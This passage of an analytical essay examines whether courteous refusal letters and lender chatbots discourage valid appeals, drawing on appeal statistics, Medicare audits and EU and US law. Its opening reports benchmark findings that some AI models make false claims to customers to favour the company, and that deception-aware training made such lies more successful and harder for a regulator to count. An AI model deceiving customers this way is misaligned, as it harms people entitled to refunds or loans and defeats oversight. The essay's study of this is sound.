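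The simulated customers could look up the policy and their own record, but those with more trust did so less. When dealing with the 11 models that made false claims most often, customers detected 72% of the claims if they started with low trust and 32% if they started with high trust. The share of false claims that succeeded rose from 18% with low trust to 58% with high trust. These models made false claims in about 38% of cases, so roughly 7 in 100 entitled customers would fall for one if they started with low trust, and 22 in 100 if they started with high trust.

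This matters for warm wording if warmth makes people more trusting, and Sun and Wang's experiment with compliments gave some reason to think it does. But KnownLieBench didn't vary warmth, and its customers were programs that checked less when their trust was high, so its figures can't show how real people would react to a warm assistant.

The researchers also trained a few open models further. Rewarding honesty reduced false claims, while rewarding results favorable to the company didn't significantly increase them. The second result is mildly reassuring about lenders that tune their assistants for business results, but the experiments were small. Training that graded models on deception didn't much change how often they made false claims under the business goal, but it made the false claims in ordinary conversations more successful, which a regulator who only counted false claims would have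 missed.

Some companies will want an assistant to keep reasons secret without lying about them. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund assistant finds that the company has flagged a customer as a "critical" risk, which disqualifies her from refunds. Following the company's policy, it plans to keep the flag secret and tell her that her case needs specialized review. This caution is good by the standards of a study of data leaks, but it keeps a customer who was flagged by mistake from learning the one fact she could dispute.

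*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes training assistants to balance customer satisfaction against cost. In one conversation about a food delivery, a weaker model repeats generic apologies and requests for a photo until the customer gives up, with a satisfaction score of 1 out of 5. The better model asks what was wrong with the food and may offer a voucher. This is an improvement for the customer, but a voucher can also be one of Goffman's consolation prizes. Training that rewarded only satisfaction and low cost would not reward a model for finding out whether the customer was entitled to a full refund.

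Rules about evidence can prevent some of this. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, instructs the company's agent to address the customer's dissatisfaction and help keep her as a customer, but to promise refunds and compensation "only when supported by the record". This stops an assistant from winning goodwill with promises the company won't keep. But the loan applicant's record is wrong, so an honest assistant that relied on it would politely repeat the lender's mistake. To find the mistake, the assistant would have to check the date on the payslip.

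## Whether the challenges that disappear are the ones that should have been made

When a kinder refusal letter reduces appeals, it may have kept wrongly refused applicants from getting their refusals reversed, or it may only have saved people with no case the time it takes to appeal. The total number of appeals is consistent with both explanations.

### Three ways for appeals to fall

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, and 100 of these refusals are wrong under its own rules. With the old letter, 30 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 90 of the 900 correctly refused applicants. If reviewers always decide correctly, 30 of the 120 appeals (25%) succeed. The lender then switches to a courteous letter and changes nothing else. The table shows three possible results.

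| | Valid appeals | Hopeless appeals | All appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 30 | 90 | 120 | 25% |
| Both kinds fall by a third | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Only hopeless appeals fall | 30 | 45 | 75 | 40% |
| Valid appeals fall most | 15 | 75 | 90 | 17% |

The size of the fall in appeals is a misleading sign of suppression here, because the harmless letter produces the largest fall, from 120 to 75, and the most harmful letter produces the smallest, from 120 to 90.

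People might be embarrassed to complain to someone kind, which could reduce valid and hopeless appeals alike. If the letter mainly calms people who would have appealed out of anger, hopeless appeals might fall most. But a promise that the lender looked "with real care" could be more likely to discourage applicants whose only ground for appeal is a mistake they haven't found yet.

The success rate of appeals helps distinguish these cases. It rises from 25% to 40% if only hopeless appeals disappear and drops to 17% if valid ones disappear fastest. The AppealMod form, which seems to have put off mainly hopeless appeals, raised the rate from 11% to 32%. But if both kinds fall by a third, the rate stays at 25%, even though ten wronged applicants have given up.

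The number of successful appeals per 1,000 refusals is more informative, because it does fall in that case, from 30 to 20. If the lender chose at random who got which letter, both groups would contain about the same share of mistakes, and the fall would be good evidence of suppression. But most organizations change a letter for everyone at once. If the lender also repaired its date reader and made a third fewer mistakes, that alone would reduce successful appeals from 30 to 20.

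Only the refusals that nobody appealed can show whether the letter put people off or the lender repaired its software. Of these refusals, 80 (about 9%) would be mistakes in the first case and about 47 (5%) in the second. An auditor could usually tell which happened by reapplying the lender's rule to a random sample of roughly 500 of these files. The sample has to be random because an auditor who picked out suspicious files would find plenty of mistakes without learning how common they are.

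Hopeless appeals also take time and money, so a fall in both kinds of appeal brings some savings. Suppose, as before, that a review takes $60 worth of an applicant's time and that winning saves her $400. When both kinds of appeal fall by a third, ten wronged applicants each lose $340, or $3,400 in all, while thirty others save $60 each, or $1,800. If each review also costs the lender $50, the lender saves $2,000 on the forty reviews it no longer does. The letter then seems to produce a small overall gain, but the losses all fall on the applicants the lender wronged.

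### Phone calls from Dutch municipalities

The closest real case involves phone calls instead of letters. In the Netherlands, people who disagree with an administrative decision must file an objection with the authority that made it before they can go to court, as Wever and Marseille explain in *Neutrality and the Dutch Objection Procedure* (2017). The authority then reconsiders the decision. Many authorities have adopted an "informal approach", in which an official phones the objector soon after the objection arrives, asks what the problem is and looks for a way to settle it.

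Mein and Marseille (2020), in *Onderzoek ‘informele aanpak’ bij bezwaar*, studied this approach in five municipal organizations in North Holland, one of them a district of Amsterdam. The phone call was official standard practice in all five, but they differed greatly in how often they called.

| | Objections | Objectors called | Objections withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purmerend, 2015 | 442 | 73% | 44% |
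| Purmerend, 2017 | 200 | 86% | 44% |
| Amstelveen/Aalsmeer, 2015 | 553 | 38% | 43% |
| Amstelveen/Aalsmeer, 2017 | 545 | 19% | 17% |
| Zaanstad, 2017 | 982 | 70% | 32% |
| Amsterdam Centrum, 2017 | 1,226 | 15% | 12% |
| Alkmaar, 2017 | 582 | not recorded | 21% |

Mein and Marseille conclude that more calls generally go with more withdrawals, and suspect that a call makes a withdrawal more likely. But they could not match calls to withdrawals case by case, and the municipalities' records were limited. Amsterdam Centrum, for instance, probably made more calls than it recorded.

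The figures for Amstelveen/Aalsmeer show why this warning matters. In 2015 there were 236 withdrawals but only 212 recorded calls, so at least 24 people withdrew without a recorded call. By 2017, withdrawals had fallen by 143 and calls by 111. Even if each of those 111 calls would have led to a withdrawal, the drop in calls cannot explain the other 32. In Purmerend, calls became more common, but the share of objections withdrawn did not change. But the number of objections fell by more than half, so the mix of cases may have changed too. Officials in Alkmaar made few calls, yet a fifth of objectors withdrew.

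People may also withdraw an objection because they got some or all of what they wanted. In a separate volume of the study, *Onderzoek ‘informele aanpak’ bij bezwaar* (Mein, 2020) describes why 50 interviewees withdrew theirs. Some had heard from an official that the law or the municipality's policy gave them little chance. Others withdrew because the municipality admitted a calculation mistake or agreed to make a new decision once they sent missing information. In Purmerend, the solutions included a temporary disabled parking permit and permission to fell some of the disputed trees.

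An official in Zaanstad phoned an objector and explained that the municipality had missed its own deadline, which entitled the objector to the permit. The objector hadn't known this and might never have found out. A good refusal letter should give people the same kind of information. In another Zaanstad case, the municipality had broken a promise, and officials apologized several times and suggested an alternative. The objector appreciated their sympathy but still called the broken promise "absolutely unreasonable". The alternative may have been a fair settlement or one of Goffman's consolation prizes, depending on what the original promise was worth.

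Mein and Marseille found no sign that officials had pressured anyone to withdraw. This is only partly reassuring, because the municipalities chose whom the researchers could interview, and Mein acknowledges that simple cases and contented people may be overrepresented. Practical obstacles and objections also kept the researchers from listening in on the calls as planned, and the 233 case files they read contained little about what officials had said.

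Advice given without pressure can still be wrong. An official can be polite and sincere but mistaken in telling an objector that her objection has little chance, and she will remember the conversation as pleasant. The official works for the authority that made the decision, and the objector usually can't check the estimate without a lawyer. The study relied on reports from objectors and officials, so it can't show how many withdrawn objections would have succeeded.

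The success rate of the remaining objections would not show it either. In the municipalities that called most, the cases left for a formal hearing were harder, because officials had already dealt with many simple ones by phone. Suppose the lender in the invented example phones everyone who appeals, admits 15 mistakes, and persuades 15 people with hopeless appeals to drop them. That leaves 15 valid appeals and 75 hopeless ones, a success rate of 17%, the same as in the most harmful case in the first table. But all the wronged applicants who appealed get their loans. An organization that wants to know whether its calls are helping has to record why people withdrew and whether it changed the decision.

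The Dutch interest in friendly procedures owes much to research on procedural justice. Doornbos (2017), in *Voorbij procedurele rechtvaardigheid* ("Beyond procedural justice"), accepts that such procedures matter but argues that a strong focus on how people experience them can lead researchers to overlook other questions, such as why citizens refrain from going to court and why so few of those who do go win. She later sat on the advisory committee for the study of the phone calls. Mein and Marseille refer to her criticism when they report that objectors typically rated their hearings 7 or 8 out of 10, and they note that these ratings are separate from the outcome.

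Her point applies especially to withdrawn objections. People can be wrong even about simple features of a procedure. Wever and Marseille cite a study in which people who had objected to decisions by the Social Insurance Bank believed an independent committee had heard them, although civil servants always held the hearings there. An objector who can't tell who heard her case is unlikely to know whether an official assessed it correctly over the phone. Interviews with objectors also leave out everyone who received a wrong decision and never objected.

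### What reversal rates leave out

Published appeal figures usually show what share of decisions people appealed and what share of those appeals succeeded. Some of the best recent figures concern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. These plans often require prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organization KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they appealed.

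Other kinds of decision have very different rates. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims for treatment that patients had already received, under plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed fewer than 1% of them. KFF reports that insurers rejected 66% of appeals, although its printed counts give 63%. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two new inspector general reports, which give separate rates for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

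| Denied request or claim | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims | under 1% | about a third |

The appeal figures alone can't show what share of all Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. About 80% of appeals succeed, but those successes amount to only about 9% of all denials. If every denial were appealed, the share overturned could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the additional appeals succeeded, to 98%, if all of them did.

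Appealed denials aren't a random sample, because patients and doctors choose which ones to appeal. They are more likely to appeal when the treatment is very important, when the evidence is strong or when somebody in the doctor's office has time to help. Many others don't appeal because they don't know how or because they expect to lose. In the figures for care after a hospital stay, the kind of denial that people appealed least often was the one insurers overturned most often, which fits this explanation. But the figures cover only three kinds of care, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

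A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. If the woman with the payslip had first uploaded one that was 70 days old, then sent a newer one with her appeal, the lender could have been right both to refuse her and to accept her later. Her appeal would have been useful without being a valid challenge to the first decision.

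Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons of their own. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's quality rating. If few patients appeal, reversing a denial may be cheaper than defending it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans have no automatic independent review, which may partly explain their lower rates. The 67% figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers have become less willing to reverse denials since 2024.

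Social media and shopping platforms publish similar statistics under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the largest platforms' reports. YouTube reversed 9.6% of appealed decisions and the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%. These rates can't show which company makes more mistakes, because they come from different kinds of dispute and because a platform that moderates badly would still have a low rate if it rejected most complaints.

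YouTube imposed 1.5 million of the nearly 1.7 million suspensions that platforms gave users for making "manifestly unfounded complaints". Such penalties are presumably meant to deter hopeless appeals, but they may also deter users who aren't sure they are right.

According to Maynard, independent dispute bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025 and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. That rate may overstate how often the platforms' own reviewers miss mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favor when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. In those cases nobody outside the platform has judged whether the post broke the rules.

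### A random audit of refused treatments

An audit avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. The US HHS Office of Inspector General audited Medicare Advantage denials in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 250 refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. Removing ineligible cases left 430.

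Medical billing experts checked each file against the coverage and billing rules. When the question was whether a patient needed the treatment, a physician read the medical records. If that physician thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to agree.

The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should normally have approved them. Within three months, insurers had reversed some of these denials, mostly after appeals, but those reversals made up only 3% of all denials. About 10 of every 13 mistaken denials therefore still stood. Insurers reversed every mistaken denial in the sample that someone appealed, though there were few such cases.

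KFF reports that insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019, the year of the audit, but the random sample suggested that 13% of all denials were mistaken. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year, so successful appeals came to at least 6% of all denials, about twice the 3% that inspectors found to be both mistaken and reversed. Many successful appeals may therefore have depended on new documents or on insurers giving in. Some of the gap could also come from sampling error, the three-month limit or differences between the insurers covered.

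The 13% figure depends on what counts as a mistake. In many of these denials, insurers applied their own medical criteria, such as a rule that a patient who had received a cane in the past five years couldn't have a walker. The inspectors' physicians judged that a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome needed the walker, and Medicare's rules had no such limit. But the official guidance at the time was too vague for the inspectors to decide whether insurers were allowed to add such criteria. A later federal rule, which applies to coverage from 2024, bars insurers' requirements that make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, so the rate may have changed since.

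Other mistakes were more like the misread payslip. One insurer refused to approve Botox for a patient's bladder condition because it had no records of the patient's previous use of the drug, although the doctor had sent them with the request. A letter that named the missing records would have let the doctor's office spot the error.

The audit didn't compare different refusal letters, so it can't show whether their wording kept anyone from appealing. It does show that most valid challenges can fail to arrive, at least within three months, and that ordinary appeal statistics wouldn't reveal this. When an insurer refuses to pay for past treatment, the one with a reason to object is often a provider that deals with insurers every day. The inspectors estimated that 18% of these refusals were mistaken and that insurers had reversed a third of those.

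A software fault caused one of the payment refusals. An insurer's system had matched a physical therapy provider to the wrong tax number, so it treated the provider as out of network and rejected its $108 claim. The insurer found the fault after the inspectors asked for the file, and told them it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

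## What refusal notices and assistants should have to say

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit assessment company's software had rated her a bad risk. The assessment company later sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal it should have explained. This reply was as pleasant as the lender's warm refusal message and even less useful. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a leading judgment on what Europeans can find out about an automated refusal.

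### Reasons and review in European law

The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person contest the decision, express their point of view and have a human intervene.

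Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people ask for that information. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right mainly exists to help people contest the decision, so a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

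If the woman with the payslip lived in the EU, the explanation "unable to verify employment" would hardly meet this standard, but "Our software read the date on your payslip as November 17" probably would.

The press release also suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This is useful but risky, because in John-Mathews's experiment, "what if" explanations drew fewer critical comments about a sexist refusal than no explanation did. A bank could follow the Court's suggestion by saying it would have approved a smaller loan, and so draw attention away from a figure it had got wrong. Refusal notices that include a "what if" should therefore also give the data used.

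A person also needs a way to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the Austrian company to disclose its formula, the value it gave each of the customer's characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. When a company claims that such information would reveal trade secrets or violate other people's privacy, the EU Court instead requires it to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

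The GDPR has two weaknesses as a remedy for unnoticed mistakes. People usually have to ask for an explanation of their own case, and someone who trusts a polite refusal has little reason to ask. Enforcement can also be slow, and few people would spend years on a dispute over a €10 phone contract. In one such case, an Austrian court ruled in the customer's favor in October 2019, and the EU Court answered the remaining questions in February 2025.

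### The AI Act's uncertain date

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to identify machines and a further right to an explanation. The duty to identify machines is in Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) explains that people must know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that AI-generated text must carry a detectable mark of its origin. Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These rules might stop an applicant from mistaking a generated message for an employee's personal attention, but they don't require a lender's chatbot to say whether it can change a refusal.

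Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if software didn't make the decision alone. But it creates no right of appeal, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organization, argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, though Article 86 doesn't mention challenges.

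It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers that the article would apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are. A refused applicant could argue that her right already exists, and the lender could answer that no system yet counts as high-risk.

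The postponement also covers the duty to tell people that an organization is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Until December 2027, an applicant might therefore have a right to an explanation under the AI Act, even though the act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her that such a system was used. Systems already in use by then will come under the act only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Read literally, this could exempt a bank's old scoring system until the bank makes such a change.

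### Rules for platforms, lenders and other countries

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more complete rules on notices, but only for online platforms and similar services. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons, even if the user doesn't ask for one. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, identify the rule and explain how to seek redress. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone.

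The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from November 20, 2026. It requires a lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment to tell the applicant that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

As the model forms showed, US credit law gives applicants reasons or a right to request them, but no right to a second decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for companies to automate significant decisions, but requires them to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

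California's regulations on automated decisions cover matters such as lending, housing and jobs, and businesses already using the technology must comply by January 1, 2027. People can ask how a system reached its result in their case. They can often opt out of automated decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn them. But much of the data lenders hold is exempt because a federal financial privacy law covers it.

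| Rule | Reasons | Review | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Mostly on request | Human intervention and a right to contest | Concise and plain |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | Must disclose AI |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request | No | Clear |
| Consumer Credit Directive | On request | Human assessment, mentioned in the refusal | Clear |
| DSA | In the notice | Free complaint, not decided by software alone | Clear and specific |
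| US credit rules | In the notice or on request | No | Reasons must be specific |
| UK's 2025 act | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest | No rule on sympathy |
| California's regulations | On request | Often an opt-out or a human appeal | Plain |

None of these rules limits how sympathetic a refusal may sound. General consumer law in many countries does prohibit deceptive statements, which might include a false claim that somebody looked at an application "with real care" but would not include a sincere "we're so sorry".

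### What developers tell their models

The companies that build language models also publish rules for how the models behave, and these rules still matter when a lender builds an assistant on one of them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 for its Claude models, lets businesses restrict the topics a model discusses and give it a persona. Regardless of what the business wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere. The constitution asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and it allows compassion in how Claude frames bad news but rules out misleading people.

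OpenAI's Model Spec warns against flattery and automatic agreement. By default, it also forbids misleading users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It still allows a model to keep a business's instructions confidential.

These rules would prevent some of the worst conduct by a lender's assistant, such as inventing a policy. They would do less for an applicant who doesn't know what to ask. "I can't help with reviews" states a limit honestly, but she also needs to know that somebody else can help and that she has until May 9 to ask. The rule about withholding information comes closer to helping her, because knowing the date the software read would change her understanding. But the assistant can disclose that date only if the lender has given it access to the record.

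A developer's rules also apply only to its own models, and training may not make a model follow them reliably. In the KnownLieBench tests, some models never made false claims to customers and others often did, and a lender can choose any of them. Regulators should therefore place the duty on the organization that refuses people, whichever model it uses.

### A better refusal letter

Suppose the lender sends its refusal on March 10. A letter designed to help the applicant notice a mistake and act on it might look like this:

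> We declined your application for a $6,000 loan. If you think this is wrong, you can ask for a review by May 9, using the form below. An employee who had no part in the decision will open your documents and can reverse it. Our software made the decision. The only reason was that it read the date on your payslip as November 17, and we accept only payslips less than 60 days old. We know this is disappointing and that a reliable car matters.

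The date helps most with naming, the stage at which she realizes that something has gone wrong. If the letter said only that her payslip was too old, someone with several payslips on her computer might assume she had uploaded the wrong one. But if it gives November 17 and the payslip is dated February 17, she can find the mistake without knowing anything about the software.

This resembles the "statement of reasons" that people can request under Australian administrative law, and that Lyons and colleagues propose as a model for automated decisions. The statement sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Here the finding is that the payslip was too old, the evidence is the date the software read, and the reason is the 60-day rule. A lender with several independent reasons for refusing should give them all, so that applicants don't correct one problem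 and then get refused for another.

Applicants can assign blame more easily if the letter states who or what made the decision. "Our software made the decision" gives an applicant reason to suspect a misreading rather than a judgment about her character. The letter should also avoid presenting the lender's finding as her failing. "The software read the date as November 17" leaves open who is at fault, whereas "you did not provide a recent payslip" wrongly blames her.

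For claiming, the letter needs to offer a route, a deadline and a reviewer with power to change the result, and say what the reviewer will look at. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same decision. A human who sees only "payslip: November 17" on a screen would produce it too. A second program that reads dates correctly would be more useful here than an employee who never opens the file. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found that few considered whether human review and other existing procedures would suit algorithmic decisions.

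The argument for putting the appeal route first is that many people won't read to the end. Most Uber riders never opened the company's emails, and some banned Reddit users overlooked the reason in the message they received. Three sentences of sympathy at the beginning might lead a reader to miss the appeal deadline, a risk she doesn't face if the sympathy comes at the end. This argument is based on how people read, though, and nobody appears to have tested the order of the parts in a refusal.

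Some critics of courtesy would go further and let organizations apologize only for faults they admit. The evidence for this rule is weaker, since respectful letters didn't make rejected applicants doubt themselves in the study by Brockner and colleagues, and apologies alone barely changed what Uber riders did. The evidence better supports a narrower rule that organizations shouldn't vouch for the quality of a process in their letters unless somebody has checked it. That would remove "we looked at your application with real care", but the lender could still say it knows the news is disappointing. Once a review has found the misread date, the lender should apologize fully and say what went wrong.

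### Asking before refusing

A lender could often avoid the need for an appeal by checking with applicants before it rejects them. Lyons and colleagues note that best practice in Australian administration is to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond first. For example, the lender could ask on its website, "We read the date on your payslip as November 17. Is that right?"

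This question would reach every applicant whose payslip the software had misread, including those who would never appeal. Answering it also takes far less effort than filling in a review form. The applicant doesn't have to accuse anyone of a mistake, so embarrassment about complaining to a kind lender shouldn't matter much.

The method suits errors in facts that people know about themselves, such as dates, addresses and incomes. It would do little for someone whom a model rates as risky based on hundreds of variables, and it could help a fraudster by revealing which document aroused suspicion. Some applicants would claim their old payslips were new, so the lender would still have to check. One extra question seems a small burden for a decision made in seconds, but no experiment appears to have measured how many wrong refusals it would prevent.

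### What an assistant should add

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can confuse an applicant about whether she has complained. If she has spent ten minutes explaining her problem to a sympathetic assistant, she may reasonably think she has. If the lender doesn't count the conversation as a request for review, her deadline will pass while she waits for an answer. The Dutch study found similar misunderstandings even in formal proceedings with human officials, where people wrongly thought an independent committee had heard their objections.

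When someone asks about a refusal, the lender's assistant should say early that it works for the lender, whether it can change the decision, and whether the conversation counts as an appeal. It could say: "I'm the lender's AI assistant. I can show you what our software recorded, but I can't change the decision. This chat doesn't count as a request for a review. You have until May 9 to request one, and I can send the request for you now."

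The last offer matters most, because an assistant that can take a complaint in ordinary language and file it removes most of the effort that a form demands. An encouraging tone may then help by making an unsure applicant more willing to go ahead. Without the offer, the same tone would be closer to what Goffman's cooler does, which is to console people so that they accept a loss.

The assistant should also show the applicant the data before it explains or defends the decision. If it begins by assuring her that the refusal followed the lender's policy, it vouches for something it may not have checked. If it has access to the payslip, it should compare the payslip with the record and send any mismatch to a reviewer, even if she hasn't noticed it.

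Lyons and colleagues warn that individual appeals may not reveal faults that affect many people, and they recommend audits to find them. An assistant that handles thousands of conversations could also help by flagging when many customers dispute the same field.

An independent adviser such as ChatGPT can't see the lender's record or reopen the case, so it should ask for the refusal letter, find the deadline and compare each stated reason with the person's documents. If the payslip is 70 days old and the lender's rule is clear, the adviser should tell her so and suggest applying again with a newer payslip. It can comfort her whether or not the refusal was justified, but it should still check the reasons against her documents.

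### How people respond to notices and appeals

Research has tested some of these elements separately, mostly by asking people what they think of imaginary decisions. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports the largest set of results, from nine online surveys of between 384 and 538 Americans each. Participants read short scenarios about algorithms that chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, hired people or paid insurance claims. Some scenarios mentioned a safeguard, such as an outside audit, a notice that a computer program had made the decision, or a right to appeal to a review board. Participants rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100.

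| Scenario | No safeguard mentioned | Right to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad outcome | −4.1 | 17.9 |
| Bad outcome, partly based on race | −43.6 | −33.2 |

A right to appeal made bad outcomes seem much more legitimate but hardly affected ratings of good ones. Martin and Waldman conclude that, of the safeguards they studied, only an appeal generally helped, while common ones such as notices and impact assessments did not.

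The 22-point gain for bad outcomes is probably an overestimate. The two figures behind it seem to come from different surveys with different participants and scenarios. In the four surveys that directly compared a right to appeal with a simple notice, the right to appeal added between 1.1 and 8.3 points across all scenarios, and two of the differences were not statistically significant.

Mentioning a right to appeal could also discourage people from using it. Martin and Waldman measured legitimacy, not how many people would appeal. If the mention makes people accept a bad decision, some may feel less need to challenge it. A company could then gain most of the benefit of an appeal process that few people use. This is MacCoun's double-edged sword again, but here people also learn how to object from the reassuring words, so appeals could rise or fall overall.

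The results for race suggest a limit to this reassurance. When participants knew that race had played a part in a bad decision, their ratings were still far below zero even with a right to appeal. This is a good argument for giving reasons and appeal rights together, since the appeal right alone may reassure people about a decision they would reject if they knew its grounds.

Simple notices didn't raise legitimacy, but that isn't a reason to reject them, because their purpose is to tell people something they need to know. A notice that made people more suspicious of a faulty system would serve that purpose.

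*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used a setting closer to the loan refusal. The researchers showed 267 people descriptions of a fictional loan process for either a holiday or a home. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations improved ratings of informational justice, and the right to contest improved those of procedural justice. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either, and in further analyses it sometimes seemed to make the process look less consistent and more biased.

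So the legal emphasis on human involvement may reassure people less than lawmakers expect. Human review may still be worth having, because the woman with the payslip needs somebody to correct the date, whether or not a human reviewer makes the process feel fairer. Even with an appeal process, participants could feel that they had little influence over the outcome. That feeling could be realistic, and it could also discourage people from appealing.

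Neither study counted real appeals. The e-commerce experiment counted contacts with customer support but didn't record which refusals were mistakes. No published trial appears to have varied the wording of automated refusals and counted valid challenges. The letter and the assistant's reply proposed here are therefore reasonable guesses based on related evidence.

### What better notices might cost

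The most obvious drawback is more appeals from people with no case. On the earlier figures, a review costs the applicant $60 in time and the lender $50, and winning is worth $400 to the applicant. An extra valid appeal therefore produces a net gain of $290, and an extra hopeless one a loss of $110. A new notice is worthwhile overall if it brings in no more than about 2.6 hopeless appeals for every extra valid one.

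In the invented example, the old letter drew three hopeless appeals for each valid one. A notice that encouraged everyone to appeal, and so raised both kinds in the same proportion, would cost slightly more than it gained. A notice with a checkable fact should do better because it helps applicants tell whether they have a case. An applicant told that her payslip is from November can check the date, and will know the refusal is wrong if the payslip is only three weeks old. If valid appeals doubled from 30 to 60 and hopeless ones stayed at 90, the gain would be $8,700 for every 1,000 refusals.

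This is why reasons should get more emphasis than invitations to appeal. But the calculation counts a dollar lost by the lender the same as a dollar lost by someone it has wronged. A regulator who thinks the lender should bear the cost of its own mistakes would tolerate many more hopeless appeals.

People may also ignore a notice that is long or always the same. Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues raised concerns about information overload, and the EU Court's demand for a concise explanation reflects a similar concern. The proposed letter is only a few sentences long, and its most important fact changes from one applicant to the next. It would be much less useful if lawyers added paragraphs of general rights above the date, but they could put those on a linked page.

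Coldness is the easiest drawback to avoid, because nothing in the proposed letter requires a harsh tone. People who defend courtesy on grounds of dignity have good reason to want both the explanation and the sympathy. If a lender responded to new rules by removing every kind word, the refusal would be more unpleasant and any mistake would be just as hard to find.

### Publishing results and testing the wording

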